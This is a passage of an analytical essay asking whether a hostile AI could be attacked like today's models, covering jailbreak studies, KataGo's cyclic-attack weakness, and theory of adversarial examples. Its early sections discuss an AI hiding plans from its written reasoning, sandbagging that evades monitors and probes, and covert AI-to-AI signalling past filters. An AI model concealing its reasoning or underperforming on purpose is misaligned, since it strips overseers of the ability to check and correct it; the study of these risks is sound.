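The main criticism is that the benefit depends on keeping the reasoning hidden. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu et al., 2025) found a similar improvement in smaller open models as long as attackers could affect only the final answer. Under the assumption that attackers could access the intermediate steps, longer reasoning made the models less robust, because more text gives more opportunities for something harmful or secret to appear.

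Whether longer reasoning would protect a hostile AI may therefore depend on who can read that reasoning. Usually only the company running the AI can see it. An AI that hid its plans by leaving them out of its written reasoning would lose some of the benefit of thinking at length, unless it could reason well enough without writing its thoughts down.

### Refusals as a measure of resistance

Most of this evidence concerns trained refusals, which a hostile AI would have little use for. It would need to keep its plans secret, continue to work competently and preserve its aims.

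Anthropic's *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured the "jailbreak tax", the loss of performance that a complicated jailbreak can cause. It tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models of different abilities, using five benchmarks. Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its performance, while Opus 4.6 lost 7.7% when allowed to think for as long as possible. Boundary Point Jailbreaking got past the classifiers almost every time and caused almost no loss in any of the models they protected.

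This is bad news for companies, because someone who jailbreaks a strong model for criminal purposes gets nearly all of its ability. Whether it helps people fighting a hostile AI depends on what they want. An interrogator who got past the AI's defences could expect clear and detailed answers, which would be useful if the AI was telling the truth. Someone who hoped to confuse the AI into making mistakes would be disappointed, because confusion was a side effect mainly in the weaker models. Zhu and colleagues did find that jailbreaks hurt performance much more on tasks involving a lot of reasoning than on tasks that mostly required recalling facts, and a hostile AI's planning would presumably involve a lot of reasoning. But their jailbreaks were meant to get past safeguards. An attack built to damage the model's reasoning might do far more harm, and we can't tell from these results whether stronger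 models would resist it better.

An attack can also disrupt an agent without taking control of it. In *INFUSE*, GPT-4o-mini completed 77.5% of its tasks normally and 62.6% under prompt injection, as judged by a language model. Gemma-3-27B fell from 72.5% to 60.2%. These are older or smaller models, so a very capable AI's performance might not drop as much. Attack success rates don't measure delays and failed tasks, but these could matter to a hostile AI that had to act before people noticed it.

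An AI may find it easier to keep a secret than to refuse every kind of harmful request. The strongest safeguards in AISI's tests covered a narrow subject, and AISI notes that a subject with few harmless uses may be easier to defend, because the developer can block more of it without annoying legitimate users. An AI that had hacked one server would have an even narrower subject to avoid, and little reason to discuss it. But it would have to hide the hack while doing ordinary work, and people could look for signs of the hack in everything the AI did.

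AISI has tested something closer to this by trying to detect sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. It compared monitors, which read a model's output and written reasoning, with probes, which are classifiers that check the model's internal activity for signs of sandbagging. On small models, the probes worked well at every level of difficulty, while the monitors became less accurate as the tasks got harder. With a larger model and a more complex task that required outside tools, both methods became less accurate, possibly in part because models make more genuine mistakes on difficult tasks, and those mistakes are hard to tell apart from deliberate ones.

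That seems to favour more capable systems, but the larger model also had a harder task, so its size may not have been the cause. Sandbagging was also harder to detect when researchers had trained a model to imitate a weaker one than when they had told it to underperform. In all these tests, the models hid their ability because people had asked or trained them to. AISI had not caught a model doing so unprompted. A model with its own reasons for hiding its ability might do it better, or might reveal it in ways that nobody has yet been able to study.

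## Did superhuman strength make Go programs hard to exploit?

The language models in AISI's tests knew more biology than many experts, but they weren't better than people overall. Go programs play Go far better than any person. They also have no trained refusals for an attacker to get past, so a Go program that loses to an attack has failed at its only task.

In 2016 the program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one, and later programs are stronger. But CHAI recounts that in 2022 an amateur called Kellin Pelrine beat one of these later programs, KataGo. He used a trick that another program had found.

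### How KataGo plays

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. A player captures a group of enemy stones by filling the last empty point next to it.

KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019, learned Go through self-play, training a neural network on the results of games against itself. The network suggests likely moves and estimates each side's chance of winning. During a game, KataGo adds a tree search, which tries promising moves and likely replies, then uses the network to judge the resulting positions. *Beyond the Board* (2024), a post from FAR.AI, explains that more "visits", meaning more moves evaluated in the search, make the program stronger.

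Researchers had good reasons to expect a superhuman Go program to be robust. Unlike an image classifier, KataGo trained entirely against an opponent that was trying to beat it. An idealised form of self-play provably converges to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. An attacker also has very little freedom, since a Go player can only place a stone or pass. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

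### The cyclic attack

The researchers found KataGo's weaknesses by training another program, the adversary, against a frozen copy of it. They could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its weights, so their access was between black-box and white-box. The adversary began by playing randomly against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

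The researchers' first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with only 0.13% as much compute as KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the rules used for computer Go. The researchers easily fixed this by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result. The adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games.

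A repeat of the attack on the patched program found a weakness that was much harder to fix. The new adversary builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it with a ring, and then surrounds that ring from the outside. KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside, but it often detects the danger only one move before it loses the whole ring. For most of the game, it typically puts its chance of winning above 99%.

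With 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The adversary beat it in 97.3% of 1,000 games at that setting, or 95.7% when KataGo had the passing patch. Wang and colleagues estimated that training the adversary used about 14% as much compute as training KataGo, but a later estimate lowered this to 10%.

Searching longer helped KataGo, but it still lost most of its games against the adversary. The adversary won 82% of games when KataGo had a million visits per move and 72% when it had 10 million. Ten million visits is about 2,400 times as many as in the main test and takes more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware. Each figure comes from only 50 games, so the true rate at 10 million visits could plausibly be anywhere from 58% to 83%.

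The adversary is bad at Go, and amateurs beat it. If skill were a single scale, this would be almost impossible. Suppose an amateur beats the adversary nine times out of ten, and KataGo beats the same amateur 99 times out of 100. On the usual model for rating players, the odds multiply:

$$\frac{9}{1} \times \frac{99}{1} = \frac{891}{1}$$

KataGo should then lose to the adversary about once in 900 games, but it lost 973 games out of 1,000. General skill is therefore a very poor predictor of who wins this match. A formula that predicts attack success from the capability gap, like the one for language models, would have been completely wrong here.

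Timbers and colleagues independently got a similar result with a different program. They trained an attacker against a private replica of AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor. The attacker won 90% of games when the program didn't search and 65% when it searched with 800 visits. It's unclear whether the program was superhuman at 800 visits.

### What carried over to other programs

Wang and colleagues tested the cyclic adversary against other superhuman programs without retraining it, and it won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. This was a hard test because the adversary still used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies, so both programs kept making moves it had not predicted.

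Pelrine, one of the researchers, did far better. He studied the adversary's games, worked out the idea behind them and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public Go server. He also beat both KataGo and Leela Zero when they had 100,000 visits per move. In one game he gave the bot a head start of nine stones, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. Other people later used cyclic attacks against several more programs, including FineArt, from the Chinese company Tencent.

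So the different programs shared a weakness, but the adversary's exact method of exploiting it didn't transfer well between them. A person who understood the idea could adapt it. This is encouraging for humans who might have to attack a system they can't experiment on, provided they have a similar one to practise on.

On the other hand, although humans used the attack very well, they learned it from a machine. People had been playing and studying with KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before.

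### Why the weakness exists

KataGo used a convolutional network, which builds up its representation of the board from small neighbouring patches. A commenter on *Go has been un-solved*, a LessWrong post, suggested that such a network learns a simple way of passing information about empty points from stone to stone. This would work in more than 99.9% of cases, so training would do little to teach the network the more complicated method that rings require. The commenter was over 70% confident that some combination of convolutional networks and scarce data was the main cause of the weakness.

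Later work made the part about convolutional networks less likely, as the third repair below shows, but scarce data still looks like a good explanation. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a KataGo developer pointed out that rings rarely occur in self-play but can appear in an enormous number of different situations. The ring can be large or small, the group inside can be safe or in danger, and there can be another ring inside the first. What the program learns about ordinary fights doesn't seem to carry over well enough to these cases. Any one adversary probably finds and exploits only one or two of the many flaws.

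### Three attempts at repair

KataGo's developers started repairing the weakness in December 2022. They made 0.08% of self-play games begin from positions in which the cyclic attack was already under way, and later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, KataGo, playing without search, beat the original adversary in 94.1% of games, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website. But after more training against the repaired program, the adversary won 47% of its games at 4,096 visits, using a slightly different ring.

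Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested the official repair again along with two of their own.

One defence was iterated adversarial training. In each of nine rounds, researchers trained an adversary to beat KataGo and then trained KataGo to resist it, with 18% of KataGo's training games played against the latest adversary.

The other was to replace the convolutional network with a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. They had to train this program from scratch. It was weaker than KataGo but reached roughly the level of top humans with 32,768 visits per move, and won two of three games against professionals.

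The table gives the main results. The last column compares the total compute behind each attacker with the total behind its target.

| Target | Attack | Target's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 (no repair) | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97% | 10% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% | 6% |
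| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Final-round cyclic | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Final-round cyclic | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | New cyclic | 512 | 81% | 5% |
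| Transformer program | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

In the new "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, apparently playing as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. The KataGo developer thinks the network overgeneralised, because that rule almost never matters and the same shape is usually harmless. The mistake is only two or three moves deep, so extra search fixes it more easily than it fixes the ring.

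In February 2024 the developers added positions from the two attacks on the December version to KataGo's training. The cyclic attacker that had won 65% of its games won only 3% against the May version. Tseng and colleagues then retrained an older attacker, which won 75%. The 9% in the table includes the compute used to create that older attacker. The retraining alone took about 290 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics processor), or 0.7% of the compute used to train its target. An attacker who already has a working attack may therefore need very little compute to update it.

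The transformer's 467% seems to favour the defender mostly because the program had so little training. Its attacker had already trained at length against KataGo, and adapting it to the transformer took about 410 GPU-days, compared with 563 to train the transformer itself. More importantly, the transformer used a different kind of network and trained only on its own games, yet it had the same weakness. This makes self-play a more likely cause. A program that plays only against itself may never learn to explore positions that both sides misjudge.

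The nine rounds of training worked better than the paper's abstract might suggest. Two new attackers, which hadn't trained against the versions from earlier rounds, won 81% and 91% of games at 512 visits but failed at higher visit counts. One won only 4% at 4,096 visits. The attacker that still won 42% at 65,536 visits had trained alongside its target through all nine rounds, an advantage that a real attacker might not have. However, the repaired program had become worse at ordinary Go, losing 66% of its games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits.

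In the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much compute as learning to resist them. This helps a defender who only has to deal with a few attackers, but one who wants to be safe from attacks that nobody has tried yet also has to search for them. Wang and colleagues think that enough adversarial training might eventually make KataGo impractical to exploit, and Tseng and colleagues also leave open the possibility of a full defence, but neither group had achieved one.

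The repaired programs still made mistakes that people find easy to avoid. Tseng and colleagues proposed calling a system "human-robust" if no person of ordinary skill could take over at certain points and reliably do much better. None of the programs met this standard, because even an amateur could defend against the attacks almost every time, usually by capturing the group inside the ring.

### Newer programs

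A network that mixes convolutional and transformer layers may be more promising than a pure transformer. Ju, Wu and colleagues alternated the two in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, a 2025 conference paper. On 24 games from the original attack, their network reduced what they call the attack probability from 70.44% to 23.91%. It also played better in general. But an adaptive attack would be a much harder test than games from an old one.

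KataGo itself has since moved to transformers. *Transformers are here*, an undated notice from AI Sensei, which sells Go analysis, reports much stronger analysis and fewer misreadings in complicated fights, but gives no results against adversarial play. The latest official version that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024, so it isn't clear whether the cyclic attack still works on the 2026 versions.

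In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a three-game match, but only with a head start of two stones, as The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports. The handicap was worth about 18 points and gave him an estimated 99% chance of winning at the start of the deciding game. Before the match, Shin said that beating AI in an even game was "currently impossible", according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*.

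Shin spent months studying KataGo, but reports of the games describe strong conventional play. In the second game he followed a standard opening sequence for more than 50 moves without a mistake, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. He won the third by calmly securing territory. The best player in the world needed a two-stone head start to beat KataGo this way, whereas Pelrine, an amateur, had given an earlier version nine stones and won. The versions and playing conditions differed, but the contrast illustrates how much more exploiting a specific weakness can help than general skill.

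### Anti-computer chess

Strong chess players could once trouble computers fairly reliably by steering the game into blocked positions where nothing happened quickly, but this eventually stopped working. The engines it had worked against were excellent at short-term tactics but could look only a limited number of moves ahead, and they often misjudged slow plans.

In November 2003, Garry Kasparov beat X3D Fritz in the third game of their New York match by blocking the position with pawns and gradually advancing on one side while the program shuffled its pieces. The match ended 2–2. In 2008, Hikaru Nakamura used a similar approach to beat Rybka, one of the strongest engines of its day, in a 271-move online blitz game. Rybka evaluated its position as winning and gave up material to avoid a draw, which let Nakamura break through.

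By then such wins were rare in serious play. Ruslan Ponomariov's victory over Fritz in Bilbao in November 2005 is usually considered the last by a human against a leading engine under normal tournament conditions. A year later, Deep Fritz beat world champion Vladimir Kramnik 4–2. Faster computers and better programs had probably made the old weaknesses too small or too hard to reach for a person to exploit.

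Chess therefore gives the second position some support, because a whole style of attack apparently stopped working as programs got stronger. But the chess evidence covers only attacks that people could think of and carry out at the board. Before 2022, Go looked much the same, because nobody seemed able to beat the best programs on even terms, yet those programs already had the ring weakness.

### Average strength and worst-case error

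Game theorists measure worst-case weakness by exploitability, the amount by which the best possible opponent does better than it could against perfect play:

$$\text{exploitability}(\pi) = \max_{\pi'} u(\pi', \pi) - v$$

Here π is the program's way of playing, u(π′, π) is the average result for an opponent who plays π′ against it, and v is the opponent's result when both sides play perfectly. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the players take each colour equally often, then v is 0.5 and exploitability is at most 0.5. An adversary wins 97.3% of its games against KataGo, so KataGo's exploitability at that setting is at least 0.473, close to the maximum. At 10 million visits, the win rate is 72%, so exploitability is at least 0.22.

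Go is too large a game for anyone to calculate exactly how exploitable a program is. A successful attack gives only a minimum, and a program could still be highly exploitable even if an attack on it fails.

The Go results show that a system far above human level can still make mistakes that a beginner could avoid. But KataGo couldn't change the rules, refuse to play or go after the people studying it, as an AI in an open conflict might.

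## Is vulnerability to attack unavoidable?

KataGo kept losing to attacks involving rings of stones after three attempts to fix the weakness, but that doesn't prove it can't be fixed. A much stronger AI would also be vulnerable to attack if the vulnerability of machine-learning systems comes from learning itself, but it might not be if the vulnerability comes from today's methods.

*Adversarial examples from computational constraints* (Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, 2018) lists four possible reasons why all known classifiers are vulnerable. A robust classifier may not exist. One may exist but take too much training data to learn, or too much computation. Or researchers may not have found the right algorithm yet. If no robust classifier exists, a hostile AI could do nothing about it. If the problem is data, it could gather more, and if the problem is computation, more computing power would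 help unless the amount needed was astronomical. If people have missed the right algorithm, a cleverer system might find it.

### Small error sets in high dimensions

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (also known as *Adversarial Spheres*), trained a network on the artificial task of telling apart points on two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. The spheres had 500 dimensions, so each point was a list of 500 numbers. After training on 50 million points, the network made no errors on 20 million new ones. An attack still found errors on the inner sphere at an average distance of 0.18 from randomly chosen points, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. The attack moved points only along their own sphere, so the right answer never changed.

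Errors can be rare and still lie close to most points. Suppose a classifier gets 1% of the inner sphere wrong. On average, the errors are furthest from other points if they form a single cap around one pole. On an ordinary globe, this cap would reach only about 11 degrees from the pole, and a traveller on the equator would have to go 1.37 times the globe's radius to get there. In 500 dimensions, almost the whole surface lies close to the equator, and a typical point is only about 1/√500, or 0.045, of the radius above or below it. A cap that covers 1% of the surface therefore has to reach down to about 0.10 of the radius above the equator, so even with this arrangement, most points are a short step from an error.

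Gilmer and colleagues proved that, up to a constant factor, the average distance to the nearest error is at most

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here p is the accuracy, n is the number of dimensions, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With 500 dimensions, the formula gives a distance of 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.21 for one in a million, so cutting the errors 10,000-fold only doubles the distance.

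The theorem does not apply to a classifier with no errors, and one exists for this task, since it only has to measure how far a point is from the centre. A simple network suited to the problem learned a perfect boundary when it had unlimited data. With a million training points, it made no errors in testing, but well over half of the 500 coefficients that defined its boundary were wrong. More worryingly, when the researchers started a network at a perfect solution and trained it further, the adversarial examples came back. The further training improved the average loss but made the worst case much worse. A very capable AI could have the same problem if it learned only from its average performance.

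Real images probably leave more room for defence. For MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the data but was an average distance of 6.59 from the images. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors only 1.3 away, so geometry alone doesn't explain its weakness. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep-learning theory, describes the sphere result as a warning about geometry that is unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

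### Limits on every classifier

Other theorems apply even to the best possible classifier. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) distinguishes these from results that depend on the classifier making errors on ordinary inputs, such as the one for spheres.

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, treated an image as a point in a cube, with one dimension for each pixel value from 0 to 1. They took any class to which the classifier assigns no more than half of the cube. A random image from that class is either misclassified already or within distance ε of a different label, with probability at least

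$$1 - U \, \frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

U measures how tightly the images in the class are packed. It is 1 if they are spread evenly over the whole cube and rises as they are concentrated in a smaller part. If U is 2 and ε is 1, the probability is over 99.9%. A CIFAR10 picture has 3,072 values, so a distance of 1 is equivalent to changing each one by about five of the 255 brightness steps, which is hard to see.

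Even a highly intelligent AI could not get around this bound, but real images may not meet its conditions. At a distance of 1, the formula guarantees nothing once U is above about 3,400. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to be similar, so real classes occupy a tiny part of the cube and U could be far larger than that. Nobody can measure U for real images, and Shafahi and colleagues call the question in their title "ill-posed" because the answer depends on the data, the attacker and the measure of distance.

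They also found that high dimension alone isn't to blame. Enlarging every digit in MNIST adds dimensions but doesn't change the fundamental limit relative to the size of the picture. When they enlarged the digits to about as many dimensions as CIFAR10 has, CIFAR10 was still much easier to attack, apparently because its pictures are more varied. If more varied data makes a model easier to attack, a hostile AI that had to understand the whole world would be more vulnerable than a model that only reads digits.

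A classifier can also avoid the bound by answering "I don't know" on most of the cube. An attacker could then push ordinary images into that region. A hostile AI that stopped to investigate every odd input would make fewer mistakes but lose time.

### Patterns that people don't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) that networks are vulnerable because they learn patterns that really do predict the label. Some of these patterns, which they call non-robust features, are so faint that a small change to the image can reverse them. People ignore these features, but training a network for accuracy does not favour a cat's ears over any other equally predictive pattern.

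The main experiment used deliberately mislabelled pictures. The researchers took each CIFAR10 training image, say a dog, and altered it slightly so that an ordinary network labelled it as another class, say a cat. They then gave it the label "cat", although it still looked like a dog. They trained a new network only on these images and labels, and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled pictures.

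| Training data | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR10 images |
|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% |
| Altered images, wrong label chosen at random | 63.3% |
| Altered images, each class always given the same wrong label | 43.7% |

Guessing would have given 10%. In the last row, the visible content consistently matched the wrong answer, yet the network still chose the right one far more often than guessing would. The tiny alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real cats. In the reverse experiment, Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features that a robust network used. Ordinary training on these images produced a fairly robust classifier.

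The theory also explains transfer, since models that learn from similar data are likely to pick up the same faint patterns. But it doesn't cover every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran had built some that don't use such features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and treats them as blind spots specific to one set of weights. People who practised on a similar model might find the patterns it shares with the target but miss the target's own blind spots.

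If Ilyas and colleagues are right, a more capable AI could be more vulnerable, because it would find more of the faint patterns. But an AI that knew about the problem could train itself to ignore them, though it would lose some accuracy.

A more recent explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The features then share dimensions and interfere with each other, so an attacker can change one by altering others. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) found that in toy models, changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and vice versa. In ResNet18, a real image network, the researchers could test only whether robustness affects superposition, because they couldn't control superposition directly. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) concludes that superposition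 is enough to cause vulnerability but isn't the only possible cause. The review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that in that paper's experiments, attack transfer between separately trained models rose from 5% to 98% as correlations in the data forced the models to arrange their features alike.

A larger network would have more dimensions, but a more capable one would also have more to represent. Superposition lets a network represent more, so an AI that got rid of it would probably need to be larger or represent less.

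### Accuracy and training data

Robustness can conflict with accuracy even for a learner with unlimited data. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for a task with one strong clue that is right 95% of the time and many weak ones. Suppose there are 10,000 weak clues, each averaging 0.03 in the direction of the right answer, with random noise of standard deviation 1. One alone is nearly worthless, but their average is right more than 99% of the time because the noise mostly cancels. An attacker who shifts each weak clue by 0.06 toward the wrong answer reverses that average, so a classifier that relies on it is almost always wrong.

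The theorem covers every possible classifier. If a classifier's ordinary error rate is δ, its accuracy under attack is at most 19δ. A classifier that is 99% accurate can therefore be right at most 19% of the time under attack, and one that is 96% accurate at most 76%. A classifier that uses only the strong clue is 95% accurate with or without an attack. An AI that expected to be attacked would therefore readily give up four or five points of ordinary accuracy to stay 95% accurate under attack.

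Real images may not require a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. According to *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022), *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) found that images of different classes in several standard datasets are far enough apart for a classifier to be both accurate and robust to changes of the usual size. This shows that such a classifier could exist, but it still has to be found through training.

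Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, studied how many examples it might take to learn a robust classifier. In their main model, each class is a bell-shaped cloud of points, and one example is enough to learn a classifier with 99% accuracy. To learn a robust one, any algorithm needs about √d times as many, ignoring constants and a logarithm, where d is the number of dimensions. For an image with a million values, that means about 1,000 examples. In their second model, every value is +1 or −1 before any attack, and rounding each input value to the nearer of the two removes the need for extra examples. This may be why the mostly black-and-white digits of MNIST are easy to defend.

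They saw signs of the same shortage in practice. Under attack, an adversarially trained network classified almost all of its CIFAR10 training images correctly, but only 47% of new ones.

A shortage of data is one of the less serious obstacles for a powerful AI. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (2019) shows that in the same bell-shaped model, one labelled example is enough if there are plenty of unlabelled ones. Bubeck and colleagues prove more generally that, under standard assumptions about the data, a robust classifier can be learned from relatively few examples whenever one exists. But an AI can't collect examples of a situation that hardly ever occurs, and the rings that beat KataGo were rare in its own games.

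### Model size

Robustness may also require very large models. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, studied models that fit their training data more closely than the noise in the labels justifies. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant, the most that a model's output can change per unit of change in its input. For n training examples with d dimensions and a model with p parameters, the constant has to be at least of the order of

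$$\sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

A model with about n parameters can fit n examples, but it will be steep in places, so a small change to the input can change the output a lot. A smooth fit requires about n × d parameters, where d is the number of dimensions in the input. If d is 100, that is 100 times as many.

Bubeck and Sellke applied this to real data, but warned that the exercise was highly speculative. Images vary in far fewer independent ways than they have pixels, so d has to be an "effective" dimension that nobody knows exactly. For ImageNet, a collection of 14 million photographs, they guessed a dimension of a few thousand, which gave a requirement of 10 to 100 billion parameters. At the time, networks trained for robustness on ImageNet had 100 million to a billion. However, they also cite an estimate of only about 40 for the effective dimension, which would lower the requirement to about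 560 million parameters. Researchers had already trained networks of that size without solving the problem.

The law gives a minimum size, so a model can be big enough and still be fragile. This fits the finding by Howe and colleagues that, without safety training, larger language models weren't consistently more robust. The law also assumes isoperimetry, meaning roughly that a smooth function of the data stays close to its average almost everywhere. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) shows that without this assumption, about n parameters may be enough. *Does Order Matter* (2026) reports that other researchers have since extended the law to the loss functions common in classification. If the law describes the real problem, it favours a much larger AI, since money can buy size.

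### Robust classifiers that are too hard to learn

Even if a robust classifier exists and there is enough data to learn it, finding it could take too much computation. Bubeck and colleagues constructed a task where this holds for a broad family of algorithms. A simple linear classifier solves the task on unaltered inputs, and a robust classifier exists that withstands large changes to them. But the information the robust classifier needs lies in a few randomly chosen directions, where the data look almost exactly like ordinary noise.

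The proof covers statistical-query algorithms, which learn only from averages over the data. Most known learning methods are of this kind, including the gradient descent used to train neural networks. On the constructed task, the number of queries these algorithms need to find a robust solution grows exponentially with the dimension, even if the attacker can make only small changes.

This result would be the worst of these for a superintelligent machine if it applied to the real world, because exponential growth soon exceeds what any physical computer can do. An AI might avoid the problem by using other kinds of algorithm, though Bubeck and colleagues suspect that their task is hard for those too. Nobody has shown that recognising objects or reading emails resembles this task. People also seem to do both fairly robustly, which suggests that evolution and experience produced a workable solution.

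### Theory for language models

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, a 2025 paper on filters for language models, uses cryptography to show that some filters must fail. In one of its theorems, a language model and a malicious user share a secret key. The user can then write prompts that make the model produce harmful output, and no filter that runs in a practical amount of time can distinguish these prompts from innocent ones. The proof relies on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and which most cryptographers believe exist.

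The theorem requires the model to cooperate with the user, so it has little bearing on outsiders who want to trick an unwilling AI. It is more relevant to hostile AIs that want to communicate with each other under human supervision, and it has much in common with undetectable backdoors. The paper acknowledges that the model in its main theorem is contrived and that its assumptions may look implausible at first.

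*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) argues that any system with one adversarial prompt has infinitely many. If the number were finite, one prompt would be the longest, and an attacker could make a longer one by adding a harmless request about the weather and "Ignore this" to the front. But real models accept only a limited length of text, so an attacker can't keep lengthening a prompt, and the added words might spoil the attack. Even infinitely many prompts could all exploit one flaw that a single repair would remove.

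How often attempts succeed matters more to an attacker. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) models Best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends many randomly altered versions of a request. On mid-sized open models, about 10,000 attempts were enough to resolve most of the test prompts. Contrary to earlier work, the success rate didn't follow a fixed power law, so a short test could poorly predict what a patient attacker would achieve. But this is a theory of present models, and it sets no minimum success rate for attacks on future ones.

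### Certified robustness

Mathematical proofs of robustness are the clearest evidence that learned systems don't have to be vulnerable to every small change. A leading method is randomised smoothing, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter set out in 2019. The classifier makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, labels them all and takes the most common answer. A small change to the original image barely affects the overall collection of noisy copies, so it can't overturn a large majority. If σ is the size of the noise and the winning label has a probability p above one half, no change smaller than this distance can alter the answer:

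$$R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

With σ at 0.5 and p at 0.99, R is about 1.16. Spread evenly over a CIFAR10 picture, a change of that size alters each value by only about five brightness steps. Even if 100,000 noisy copies all received the same label, R would be only about 3.8σ, because a finite sample can't establish that p is exactly 1. More noise raises this maximum but makes the picture harder to recognise, which helps to explain why DensePure's certified accuracy on photographs dropped so far when the limit was tripled.

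DensePure's results still show that robustness on real photographs is possible at such small distances. They are much weaker evidence that robustness is possible for an AI that has to read and act, because nobody can define the set of all misleading emails by distance from an honest one.

Certificates for language models are correspondingly narrow. SmoothLLM, the first for jailbreaks, applies the same idea to randomly altered copies of a prompt. Its guarantee holds only if an attack always stops working once enough of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces "always" with a probability, which is a more plausible assumption but gives a weaker guarantee. An attacker who persuades the model in plain language over several messages might not depend on exact characters.

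### Solved games

In a few games, computers have removed the problem. In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and colleagues proved that checkers, which has about 5 × 10²⁰ positions, ends in a draw if both sides play perfectly, so a program that follows their solution can't lose. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues nearly solved a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes. Even a perfect opponent could expect to win less than a thousandth of the larger opening bet per hand from their program.

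Go has more than 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, and the world has no complete list of rules, so a hostile AI couldn't protect all of its behaviour like this. It could still use exact methods for narrow jobs. For example, it might accept only commands that carry a valid cryptographic signature, which would defeat many prompt injections even if its neural network misjudged the text.

### Altered images and human vision

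People are the usual example of a robust general-purpose learner. Tsipras and colleagues point out that people are less accurate than machines on some benchmarks, possibly because they ignore the faint patterns that machines use. Human vision may therefore reflect the trade-off between robustness and accuracy that their theorem describes.

People aren't immune to adversarial images, though. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (2018), Elsayed and colleagues altered pictures to fool a group of image classifiers, then showed them to people for less than a tenth of a second. The viewers had to choose between two categories, such as cat and dog, and the alterations made them choose wrongly more often. The changes were large enough to notice on a screen, but the viewers had little time for a second look.

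Veerabadran and colleagues removed the time limit in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023). They showed people two altered versions of the same picture and asked, for instance, which looked more like a cat, even when the picture contained no cat. People chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, and still did so when no pixel had changed by more than two of the 255 steps.

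So people seem to share some of the sensitivities of neural networks, but the effect on them is far smaller. People showed only a slight preference between two pictures of a vase, whereas a network may confidently mistake the vase for a cat. The experiments probably understate human weakness, because the researchers designed the alterations to fool machines. Human vision shows that a learner can resist attacks that defeat ordinary networks, but it doesn't show that a learner could resist an attacker with full access to it.

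### Which results bind any learner

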